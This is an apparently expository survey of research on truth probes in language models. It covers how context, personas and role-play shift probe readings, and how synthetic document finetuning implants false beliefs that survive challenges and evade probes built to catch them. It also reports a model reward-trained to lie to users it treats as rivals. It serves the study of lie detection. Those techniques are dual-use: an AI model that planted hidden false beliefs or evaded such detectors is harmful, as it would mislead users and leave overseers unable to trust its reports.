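Researchers built test sets about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions, each with affirmative and negated statements. In addition to true and false statements, they included a third class of invented facts, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

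They also object to reading only the last token, because a model may not carry information about truth all the way to the end of a sentence. Their probe, sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), reads every token and learns which ones matter:

1. It treats a statement as a bag of token vectors with one label for the whole bag, and fits a linear classifier that finds the most informative tokens.
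2. It marks a token as positive if its score is high and it belongs to the part that completes the claim. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", that part is "Latvia".
3. It trains a final linear classifier on individual tokens with these new labels.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train three such probes, each to distinguish one class (true, false or neither) from the other two, then combine the three scores into probabilities. They also use conformal prediction, which calibrates the scores on held-out examples and outputs a set of labels that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. A set with one label is a confident answer, a set with several labels indicates uncertainty, and an empty set means the statement resembles none of the classes.

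Across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion weights, the older two-way probes often confidently labeled invented statements true or false. A three-way classifier that read only the last token did about as well as sAwMIL within a subject, but sAwMIL transferred better to new subjects and stayed accurate when it had to search the whole sentence.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, and concluded that models do not encode truth and falsehood on a single axis. Part of this result may come from the design, because each probe has to separate its own class from invented statements as well as from the opposite class. If invented statements lie off to one side, both directions will tilt away from them and no longer be exact opposites, even if truth and falsehood lie on one axis.

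Every statement in the third class contains invented names, so a probe could pick out the class by detecting unfamiliar names, without representing that the claim's truth is undetermined. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented statements are stand-ins for things a model doesn't know, and suggest testing with natural examples, such as events that happened after the model was trained.

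### P-StaT: treating fiction and inventions as true

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) extends this design with fictional facts, which probably appeared in the models' training data. The researchers apply their procedure, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), to the same three subjects in 21 models with about 3 to 72 billion weights.

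| Statement | World-status | Probably familiar? | Average probability of the names in such statements (Llama-3.3-70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surat is in India | True | Yes | 0.248 |
| Palembang is in the Dominican Republic | False | Names yes, pairing no | 0.240 |
| Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean | True only in a fiction | Yes | 0.182 |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | About something that does not exist | No | 0.021 |

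P-StaT takes a group of fictional or invented statements, treats them as true, and counts how many real truths lose their "true" label as a result. Let *B*₀ be the held-out true statements classified as true at first, and *B*₁ those classified as true after the change. The retraction rate is the share of *B*₀ that is missing from *B*₁:

retraction rate = |*B*₀ \ *B*₁| / |*B*₀|

If 180 of 200 true statements get the right label at first and 9 of those 180 lose it, the rate is 9/180, or 5 percent. The 20 statements that had the wrong label from the start do not count.

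Dies and colleagues apply the change in two ways. In the prompt version, they put 100 of the chosen statements before a question about whether a factually true statement is true, false or neither. In the probe version, they retrain sAwMIL with the chosen statements moved into the "true" class.

The prompts had large effects. For city locations, the median retraction rate was 51 or 53 percent with invented statements, depending on how the researchers created the names. It was 27 percent with fictional statements and 17 percent with only the fictional statements that are true in their story. For word definitions, the rate was 49 or 67 percent with invented statements, 34 percent with fictional statements, and 29 percent with only those true in their story. The difference was smaller for medical treatments.

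To control for letter patterns, a program generated the two sets of invented names from different letter pairs, one set from pairs common in the real statements and the other from pairs common in the fictional statements. Invented names with the letter patterns of fiction still caused more retractions than the fictional statements did, so letter patterns alone don't explain the gap. To control for length and format, the researchers also used a "noise" prompt made of true statements from the other two subjects. The ranking of the conditions stayed much the same when they used 20 or 50 statements, and when the baseline prompt contained true statements instead of being empty.

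When a prompt leads a model to retract an answer, the model has not necessarily changed its belief. Dies and colleagues count both "false" and "neither" as retractions, but after reading a hundred sentences about places that don't exist, a model may answer "neither" because the prompt suggests an imaginary setting.

The probe results are much smaller and do not show the same pattern. The rates below are calculated from the counts Dies and colleagues report for all 21 models combined.

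| Statements moved into the "true" class | City locations | Medical treatments | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, letter patterns of real statements | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Invented, letter patterns of fiction | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Fictional | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Fictional, true in the story | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| Noise | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Invented statements caused more retractions than fictional ones for medical treatments, but fewer for city locations. They did not clearly cause more retractions than noise (random vectors with the same average and spread as real activations) in any subject. Dies and colleagues describe the prompt and probe results as broadly aligned, but the probe results alone are weak evidence that familiarity matters.

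The probe version also leaves the model and its activations unchanged, and only the labels used to train the probe differ. A retraction therefore means that the probe's boundary has moved, and how far it moves depends on the type of probe. When Dies and colleagues repeated the test with Marks and Tegmark's averaging method, noise produced retraction rates of about 40, 54 and 79 percent in the three subjects. They attribute these rates to the method's reliance on averages, which the added vectors shift, and consider the method unsuitable for measuring stability.

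The training data are unavailable, so Dies and colleagues inferred which names were familiar to the models from how they built the statements. They took fictional names from published lists and checked invented names against databases and web searches. They also measured the average probability that each model assigned to the names in a statement, shown in the last column of the first table. Fictional names were far more probable than invented ones for cities and word definitions. The gap was smaller for medical treatments (0.064 against 0.034 in Llama-3.3-70B), where the prompts also showed the weaker difference. That fits the familiarity explanation, but three subject areas are too few to establish it.

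### Do truth probes survive unfamiliar wording?

Haller and colleagues kept the facts the same and made the wording less familiar. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, or rearranged them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. They measured how unfamiliar the wording was by perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*u*ᵢ | earlier tokens))

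Here *u*ᵢ is the *i*th of *N* tokens, and a higher value means the text was less predictable to the model. For the OLMo models, perplexity was closely related to how often short sequences from the statements occurred in the public training data.

Most earlier studies trained a probe on one set of statements and tested it on another, so a failure could have come from the probe itself. Haller and colleagues trained and tested new probes on each altered set to see whether any probe could still separate true from false. With Azaria and Mitchell's statements in their original wording, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was at least 0.96. It fell as the wording became less familiar, whether they used a linear probe, a neural network or the model's own judgment of whether the statement was true. All ten models showed some decline, and with the neural network it was steepest for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest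 model.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models represent truth in a way that depends on superficial resemblance to training text. But the decline might also occur because the model doesn't understand garbled sentences. If typing errors make a city's name unrecognisable, the model can't retrieve the city's country, and no signal of truth could form. The researchers found the same decline for questions the model had answered correctly, but those answers were to the original wording, so they don't show that the model understood the altered versions. Familiarity also can't explain all the results. Translation lowered the AUROC without raising perplexity, and the decline was sharp for some topics with very predictable text, such as American history.

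Ordinary paraphrases avoid the problem of garbled text. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tests an "honesty direction" in models finetuned on wrong answers. The direction had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording, but only 0.52 to 0.59, close to guessing, on 106 held-out questions reworded in three ways. This direction clearly failed, but it was only one direction in unusual models, and a direction trained on varied wording might not fail.

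### The case for a general truth direction

Learning to predict text could lead a model to represent truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. A model can predict the next statement in such text better if it represents whether the previous one was true. The transformer first memorised individual facts and only later developed a linear separation between true and false statements. This shows one way a truth direction could form, though the setting is far simpler than ordinary pretraining.

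In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) compared 18 ways of checking claims, using larger models and nine datasets that included rare facts and several languages. Methods that read a model's internal representations usually did better than those that used only its output probabilities. The activations therefore seem to hold information about truth beyond how probable a claim's wording is, though the methods could instead be detecting how familiar the claim is to the model.

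Whether one direction serves every subject is disputed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks mostly pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities below 0.5, and transferred only when their directions were aligned. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reply that failed transfer shows only that a probe missed a general direction, not that none exists. They also argue that the ordinary cosine is misleading. The activations in their main model have 8,192 dimensions but vary mostly along fewer than 100, so two probes can differ in thousands of dimensions that hardly affect their answers. They weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

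cosΣ(**w**₁, **w**₂) = **w**₁ᵀΣ**w**₂ / √(**w**₁ᵀΣ**w**₁ · **w**₂ᵀΣ**w**₂)

This measure explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine.

Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitional, empirical, logical, ethical and fictional. A probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. These probes failed in some conversations that gave the model a reason to say something false. A single probe did well on both these conversations and the five kinds of truth, but only when it was also trained on examples of such conversations. After removing the directions that worked across kinds of truth, the researchers still found others that worked for only one kind. They conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist.

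Steering Llama-3.1-8B along the specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers on average, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced that preference. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, which would make it useful for detecting truth even if the model does not use it.

In their fictional set, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true, whereas P-StaT would label it neither true nor false. If a probe trained on such sentences also works on real-world facts, it may be detecting whether a claim is correct within its own setting, or whether it agrees with the model's training text. To check whether the probe detects real-world truth instead, researchers could test it on claims that are correct in a famous story but false in reality, such as that all artificial intelligences follow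 the Three Laws of Robotics.

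## Testing whether a truth signal follows the world or the conversation

A truth probe might track whether a claim is true in the real world, whether it is true according to the text so far, or whether the current speaker would endorse it. For example, a probe that scores the Three Laws of Robotics as true may be tracking what is true in Asimov's stories. The same problem arises whenever a prompt contains a story, a role or an argument.

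Whether a sentence is true in the real world, whether it is true in the text, and whether the speaker endorses it can all differ. Suppose the prompt is a play in which two astronomers argue about whether the Earth orbits the Sun. Nothing in the play settles the matter, and the astronomer now speaking is sure that the Sun circles the Earth. A probe for real-world truth should give "The Earth orbits the Sun" a high score, a probe for truth in the text should score it near the middle, and a probe for the speaker's endorsement should give it a low score.

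Most probes are trained to separate only two classes, so experimenters need several contexts to tell which property a probe follows.

| Text before "The Earth orbits the Sun" | True in the world | True in the text | Endorsed by the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A realistic novel, with a believer in a circling Sun speaking | Yes | Yes | No |
| A fantasy in which the Sun does circle the Earth, with a heretic speaking | Yes | No | Yes |
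| The same fantasy, with an orthodox believer speaking | Yes | No | No |

Without such a prompt, the three properties usually agree, so training a probe on isolated statements cannot separate them. The right standard also depends on the task. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* notes that following a false passage is acceptable when the task is to stay grounded in the passage, but not when it is to be factually correct.

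### Opposite day

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how a probe's readings change as a conversation grows. The main model was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The paper used two kinds of yes-or-no questions. General questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, should have the same answer in any context. Other questions, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), concerned the topic of a particular conversation. Half the right answers were "yes", so a probe could not succeed by detecting that word.

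The researchers attached both possible answers to every question and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". This gave them a reading for wrong answers as well as right ones, whether or not the model would have given them. They trained a linear probe on general questions and summarised its readings as a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(*q*, right answer) − φ(*q*, wrong answer)]

Here φ is the probe's raw score, and the sum runs over all questions *q*. The margin is positive when right answers score higher overall and negative when the probe's reading has reversed.

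In the "opposite day" prompt, the user asks for the opposite of every real answer. The prompt then gives two example questions that the model answers wrongly, in one case by placing all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. A probe trained without this prompt separated right from wrong answers cleanly in an empty context. After the prompt, its readings reversed, with wrong answers scoring as right. A similar probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed.

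Gemma's own accuracy on general facts, as distinct from the probe's, fell from 99.0 percent in an empty context to 11.8 percent on opposite day, when the prompt asked for wrong answers. The low score mostly shows that the model followed the instruction, but it is also evidence that the model still had the facts. A model that had lost them would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing. To score far below half, it must use the right answer to pick the other one.

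The opposite-day prompt changes which answer is wanted but, unlike a conflict prompt, offers no evidence about sound or vacuums. Lampinen and colleagues therefore suspected that their probe had learned to detect the appropriate answer, which is normally also the true one because post-training encourages truthful answers. They trained a new probe on general questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling answers by whether they were true in the real world. To fit both sets, the probe had to rely on something that stayed the same when the appropriate answer changed.

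### Why one kind of context is not enough

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this problem in a small game. The prompt gives a secret value, such as an access flag set to 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. The true answer and the prescribed answer are always identical for allies, so a probe trained only on ally cases could be detecting either. For rivals, the two answers are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

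Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reward until it gave rivals the false answer every time. A probe trained on ally cases had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival cases, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of cases reached 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the truth value was still readable from them. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the inclusion of rival cases may not explain the whole improvement.

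However, an imaginary access flag has no true value outside the prompt, so Jayabahu's experiment can separate what the text states from what the model should say, but can't separate either from truth in the world. Jayabahu also acknowledges that the probe may read a retained copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two queues. The probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers. This is evidence against simple copying, but the text still determined the answer.

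Ying and colleagues tested probes on true and false statements about the real world that followed a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user expected falsehoods, the researchers labeled the true statements as lies. Probes trained on their five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so they followed neither literal truth nor the user's expectation. A probe trained on the reversed labels had an AUROC of only 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

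The single probe that did well on everything had to rank true statements above false ones in ordinary contexts and below them after the request for dishonesty. It therefore can't be detecting literal truth alone, and may instead detect whether a statement is the expected response in the conversation.

### Conversations that still reverse the reading

Lampinen and colleagues tested their more robust probe on two longer conversations. One, from an earlier study, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the researchers inserted both as though it had. The probe's readings stayed roughly the same for general questions but reversed for questions about each conversation's topic.

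The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage that were correct.

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | |
| Chakras | 77.8 | | | 0 |

The chakras conversation is the clearer case, because whether a language model has conscious experiences is disputed, which makes the "factual" label less certain in the conversation on that topic. The results on general questions make it unlikely that a long conversation simply breaks the probe, but this evidence is weakened because the researchers chose which layer to read partly by how well the probe handled such questions inside these conversations. The reversal on the conversations' own topics, however,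 appeared across many layers.

When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the readings changed in much the same way. In another test, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. The probe therefore seems to track what the current speaker endorses. If it tracked what the whole text had established, its readings should not alternate, because both sides' arguments remain in the text.

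Stories had a much weaker effect. The readings hardly moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, and a story about a language model becoming conscious moved them less than the conversations did. The stories also assert false things, so a probe that followed the claims in any text should have reacted more strongly. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the role the model plays matters more than the content it has read, and that the shifts reflect role-play rather than a change in its knowledge. But the questions after a story may be easier to interpret as questions about the real world, which could also explain the difference.

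The researchers also added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the model criticised its earlier answers. The readings for chakra questions recovered substantially but not fully. The margin for general facts unexpectedly shrank, although the model still answered 94.8 percent of those questions correctly. A change in the margin therefore does not always mean that the model's answers will change.

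Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations because each needed its own questions. They found similar reversals in the 12B version of Gemma 3 but little change in the 4B version. They read the activations after the answer was in place, so the experiment does not show that the model used this signal to choose its answer.

### Sentences that should and should not matter

The output of a probe for truth in the text should change when a passage affirms or denies a relevant claim, but not when irrelevant sentences are added. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested both requirements in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They placed supporting facts before school science questions with proposed answers. For a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight, one supporting fact was that New York is in the northern hemisphere. The researchers then marked each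 supporting fact as "correct" or "incorrect".

Researchers trained one probe for Llama 2 7B without any supporting facts. When they added these facts and marked them correct, the probe's average output was 0.78 for right answers and 0.24 for wrong ones. When they marked the same facts incorrect, the outputs were 0.59 and 0.41. The real-world answers were the same both times, so the probe's output depended partly on what the text asserted.

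But unrelated sentences also changed the reading, on average by about 90 percent as much as relevant ones, and random characters changed it about as much as real supporting facts did. For a similar probe trained with the supporting facts included, these effects fell to between 50 and 60 percent. So when a reading changes after some text, the model may not have drawn any conclusion from that text.

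Schouten and colleagues also compared OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning, a form of post-training. In the later layers, the tuned version's readings depended more on whether the text affirmed or denied the supporting facts. This suggests that this training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with what it has stored.

### Historical characters

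In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared what a speaker would endorse with what is true. Their 15 personas were ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five typical figures, such as a 1930s radio engineer. For each persona, they had a language model write 120 false claims that people of the era believed, such as that light travels through a luminiferous aether. They also collected 120 false claims that the persona would have rejected, on similar topics. Every claim in both groups is false, so real-world truth cannot explain a difference between the groups.

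The researchers induced the personas through instructions, biographical questions and answers in the prompt, or finetuning. One finetuning method used 300 replies in character. A more extensive method, Open Character Training, trained the model to match a written description of the character and also trained it on descriptions of itself as that character. For comparison, the researchers finetuned models on bad medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment, where a model expresses harmful views on many unrelated subjects.

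The researchers trained truth probes on Marks and Tegmark's statements and rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also challenged the models on false claims and asked them questions whose answers depended on those claims. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Finetuning | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
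|---|---|---|---|
| 300 replies in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows concern claims from the persona's era. In the last row, the shift was measured on claims that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, while the behavioural results also cover other falsehoods. The rows therefore don't strictly compare training methods on the same claims. They show that a model can play a character convincingly while the probe still places the character's false beliefs near other falsehoods. After finetuning on in-character replies, the model identified itself as the persona in 98.4 percent of tests.

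The persona did have a smaller effect on the probe's scores. Under every method, scores for claims believed in the persona's era fell less than scores for other falsehoods. Part of this gap is not specific to the persona. With biographical facts in the prompt, the gap for Llama was 0.88 on the probe's raw scale when the facts described the right person, 0.67 when they described other personas and 0.33 when they were neutral. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right person produced a positive gap.

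To test whether endorsement and truth are separate, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to distinguish falsehoods believed in the era from other falsehoods. It was 95.2 percent accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The truth probe's average scores for the two groups were also close, at −1.10 for falsehoods believed in the era and −0.97 for the others, compared with +0.41 for true claims accepted at the time.

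This is good evidence that the truth probe was not simply detecting what the persona would say. The cosine is the weaker part of that evidence, because Ying and colleagues found ordinary cosines misleading for comparing probes. The second probe may also separate the two groups by familiarity rather than endorsement. The aether appears in many books as a famous discarded theory, while a fabricated error about the same topic may appear nowhere.

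Sturgeon and colleagues themselves warn that truth probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear, rather than belief. This matters most for the false claims people believed in the era, because they sound plausible, unlike many of the simple errors in the probe's training data.

### Reading the model's own words in a role

The role-playing study placed its statements in the user's turn. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, object that this leaves open whether the model would have expressed them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with statements in the model's own turn, but these were also prewritten. Von Klinski and colleagues instead collected 8,916 responses from three models, with and without instructions to play characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a loyal Party member from George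 Orwell's *1984*.

In this dataset, every false response follows a persona prompt and every true one follows a neutral prompt, so a probe could predict the label from the prompt alone. The researchers therefore also placed both responses after the same persona prompt and tested whether a probe could still identify the true one. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, particularly when the prompt was the same.

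To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues built three further tests, each of which sets truth against a property that normally accompanies it.

| Property set against truth | How the test works |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one |
| The persona's belief | The prompt gives the persona a false belief but does not tell the model to express it |
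| Following instructions | The prompt asks for square brackets, and the false answer "[11]" to 7 + 6 uses them while the true answer "(13)" does not |

Every existing probe failed at least one test. A new linear probe passed all three tests and was the best overall at separating facts from the personas' falsehoods. It was trained on elementary facts, including examples whose answers conflicted with instructions. So, at least in these models, a probe could still read a signal that matched real-world truth during role-play, and many of the earlier failures came from the probes themselves.

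### Has the model changed its view?

Suppose a probe scores a claim about chakras as false in an empty context and as true after a long conversation. The model may now represent the claim as true of the world, or only as true within the conversation. Or the conversation may have moved the activations outside the range of the probe's training data, where its scores are unreliable. Distinguishing between each pair of explanations requires a different control.

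| Explanations to separate | Control | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Changed view, or truth in the text | Ask about the real world and the story in the same context | A changed view affects both answers and both readings, while truth in the text affects only those about the story |
| Truth in the text, or a probe outside its range | Use matched passages that assert opposite claims, plus unrelated text of the same length | Truth in the text makes the reading follow the assertion, while a probe outside its range may react to any added text |
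| Changed view, or a probe outside its range | Train a new probe in similar conversations with real-world labels, then test it on a new topic | If only the old probe was at fault, the new one should recover real-world truth |

Researchers can keep a conversation's length, style and topic the same by asking about the real world and the conversation in one context. After the chakras conversation, for example, they could test the same claim once beginning "In the real world" and once beginning "In the conversation above". They would also need to test it without either opening, because "in the real world" may itself prompt the model to drop its role. Lampinen and colleagues didn't specify a setting in their questions, so their main results can't show whether the model's view of the world changed or the signal followed what was true in the text. The argument between two copies makes a lasting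 change of view unlikely, since the view would have had to change at every turn.

Truth in the text and an unreliable probe can also both contribute to one reading, as the results of Schouten and colleagues suggest.

Training a new probe can itself introduce an error. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 instructions and trained a new probe on ally cases for each. One of these probes had an AUROC of 0.080 on rival cases, while a single probe trained earlier and left unchanged scored 0.986 on the same cases. Both were perfect on held-out ally cases, and the apparent reversal on rival cases came from the retraining. Researchers therefore need to report results from both an unchanged probe and a retrained one. Sturgeon and colleagues did this for Open Character Training in Llama, where the gap between claims believed in the era and other falsehoods was 0.20 with retrained probes but 0.04 with the original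 one. After further analysis, much of that difference was attributed to the original probe's scale, which no longer fitted the finetuned models.

Even if a new probe recovers real-world truth, the model may not use that information. In the reward-trained Gemma model, adding the direction from Jayabahu's better probe to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Researchers can also test whether a model treats a claim as true by challenging the claim directly and asking questions that depend on it. When Sturgeon and colleagues challenged the models they had finetuned on in-character replies, the models often retracted the false claim while still speaking as the character, which suggests they had not come to treat the claim as true.

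## Storing false facts on purpose and testing whether the model treats them as true

Sturgeon and colleagues finetuned their models on in-character replies, which mostly taught the models a way of speaking. Other researchers try to change what a model treats as true about the world. They train a chosen falsehood into its weights, then test what the model does with that falsehood.

Training a model on false claims is the most direct way to separate storage from truth, which usually vary together in ordinary test sets. If researchers train a model on the claim that cakes bake best at 450°F, the weights store that claim even though it is false and the model's training data also included the correct temperature, usually 350°F.

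| Statement | Met in training? | True of the world? | Treated as true, if the implant works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes bake best at 450°F | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cakes bake best at 350°F | Yes | Yes | No |
| A true fact that the researchers also trained in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A falsehood the model has never met | No | No | No |

A method that detects whether the model has been exposed to a statement gives the first two statements the same label, but one that detects what the model treats as true should label the statement that is false in reality as true, and the true one as false.

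### How researchers implant a claim

Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on generated documents that presuppose a chosen claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. For each claim, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world where it is true. The description answers questions that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether Earth's year would differ in length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

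A language model then proposed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, wrote documents of each type and revised them. The researchers finetuned Llama on 40,000 of these, about 20 million tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Every synthetic document began with a short marker that Llama was not trained to predict. Without the web pages and the marker, Llama kept bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

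They compared this with two methods that take less computation. For prompting, they had a language model write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) and kept the most effective one. For direct weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, a newer method of the same kind as ROME, and split each description into single-sentence edits. They also sorted the claims by plausibility.

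| Category | Example | What pretraining had stored |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts the claim |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with the claim on inspection |
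| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that plainly contradicts it |

Slocum and colleagues want implanted claims to have what they call belief depth. A claim has depth if the model uses it in related reasoning, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the same way it represents genuine knowledge.

| Test | Prompting | Direct weight editing | Synthetic document finetuning |
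|---|---|---|---|
| Use in related tasks | Frequent, except for egregious claims | Rare | Frequent, except for egregious claims |
| Challenge and self-scrutiny | Belief drops sharply | Claims do not hold up | Most claims survive, but some egregious ones do not |
| Ordinary truth probe | Most claims read as true | Poor results | Most claims read as true |
| Probe trained to catch implants | Catches the claims | Catches the claims | Misses all after-cutoff claims and 3 of 5 before-cutoff claims |

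The researchers could partly predict in advance how successfully a false claim would be implanted by measuring its plausibility. They gave the original model a choice between the true and false versions of each claim and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. Across the 24 claims, this probability explained about 60 percent of the variation in success on most measures. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well.

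### Using the claim when nobody mentions it

To test whether the model uses a claim, the researchers gave it tasks where the claim matters but does not appear in the question. For example, after the cake training, they asked it to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false version of the claim. It discarded unclear answers, so the results are shares of the clear answers only.

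The original model's score matters here too, because that model already agreed with many of the false claims about events after its training cutoff. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and implanted the claim that they had not happened. That claim would be plausible even to a model that had not been trained on it.

Implanted claims sometimes affected a model's answers about distantly related subjects. A model trained on the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. These wider effects seem to depend on the variety of the documents. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them all paraphrases of one description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones.

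A direct question can therefore make a claim look more firmly held than it is. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) measured how large this effect can be. They trained eight models on repeated false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained a copy of each on the true capitals, with the same number and order of statements. When the true and false capitals were compared directly, the models trained on false statements preferred the false one in 95.8 to 100 percent of cases.

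The researchers then used the same models in a guessing game. A model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. After false training, the rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. Falsely trained Qwen3.5-9B chose the false capital in 99.6 percent of direct comparisons, but its answers led to that city in only 2.7 percent of games. After truthful training, its answers led to the right capital in 99.4 percent of games, so the questions were not too hard for it.

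Tian and Rizoiu trained on short repeated statements, so their figures do not apply to models trained on varied documents. But the paraphrase experiment supports the same conclusion, that repetition is enough to change a model's answer to a question but is much less reliable at changing what the model infers.

### Challenging the claim

A model may use a claim in its reasoning and still abandon it when challenged. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling models they had been finetuned on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". They also asked the models to find the errors in text that supported the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

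One of the false claims was that Kansas voters passed a constitutional amendment in August 2022 removing protections for abortion, when in fact they rejected it. The prompted model asserted the false result at first, then corrected itself when told to examine its beliefs. The model that was finetuned on documents kept asserting the false result when given the same instruction. In the debate, it defended the claim with details such as high turnout in rural counties.

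Giving a model more time to reason made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. The model switched between the true and false versions in at most 10 percent of cases. One answer about cakes gave 350°F as the common advice but still recommended 450°F. The model's weights evidently stored both temperatures, but it treated the false one as correct. The researchers caution that current training may not teach models to question their firmly held beliefs.

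A simulated web search was more effective. Belief in the implanted claim fell substantially when the search returned a full account of the true version. However, a search that returned the false version shifted the original model, which had stored the truth, by a similar amount. As in other conflicts between prompt and memory, models give a lot of weight to detailed text in the prompt. Dropping a claim after reading such text is therefore poor evidence that the claim was shallowly stored.

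The model trained on the inverse cube law, one of the egregious claims, used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to critique a passage that stated it.

### Two kinds of truth probe

For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge. They then applied it to pairs of true and false versions of a fact, such as 350°F and 450°F. They counted an implant as successful only if the probe scored the false version as true and the true version as false. This rules out a probe that scores everything in the finetuning documents as true, as long as the documents do not also state the original fact.

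For most claims, both finetuning on documents and prompting passed this test, even though the prompted models abandoned the claims when challenged. A reversed probe reading therefore doesn't show that the model will keep treating the claim as true. The probe may track whichever answer the prompt makes appropriate, as Lampinen and colleagues' first probe did with the "opposite day" prompt.

The second test checks whether a probe can detect the implanted falsehoods. The researchers finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false and 20 true claims, then added 20 facts they had not implanted to the probe's dataset. They trained a linear probe on 59 of the 60 to separate true from false by real-world labels, and tested it on the one left out. If the probe labels an implanted falsehood it has not seen as false, some direction in the activations still separates such falsehoods from truths. The implanted true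 facts keep the probe from succeeding just by recognising what finetuning added. When the researchers removed those facts from the probe's training, it labelled more of the before-cutoff falsehoods as false.

The after-cutoff claims that this probe could not distinguish from genuine knowledge are weak evidence of belief, because nothing in the model's weights contradicted them. The three before-cutoff claims are stronger evidence, because the probe could not distinguish them either, even though the model had stored reports from pretraining of what really happened.

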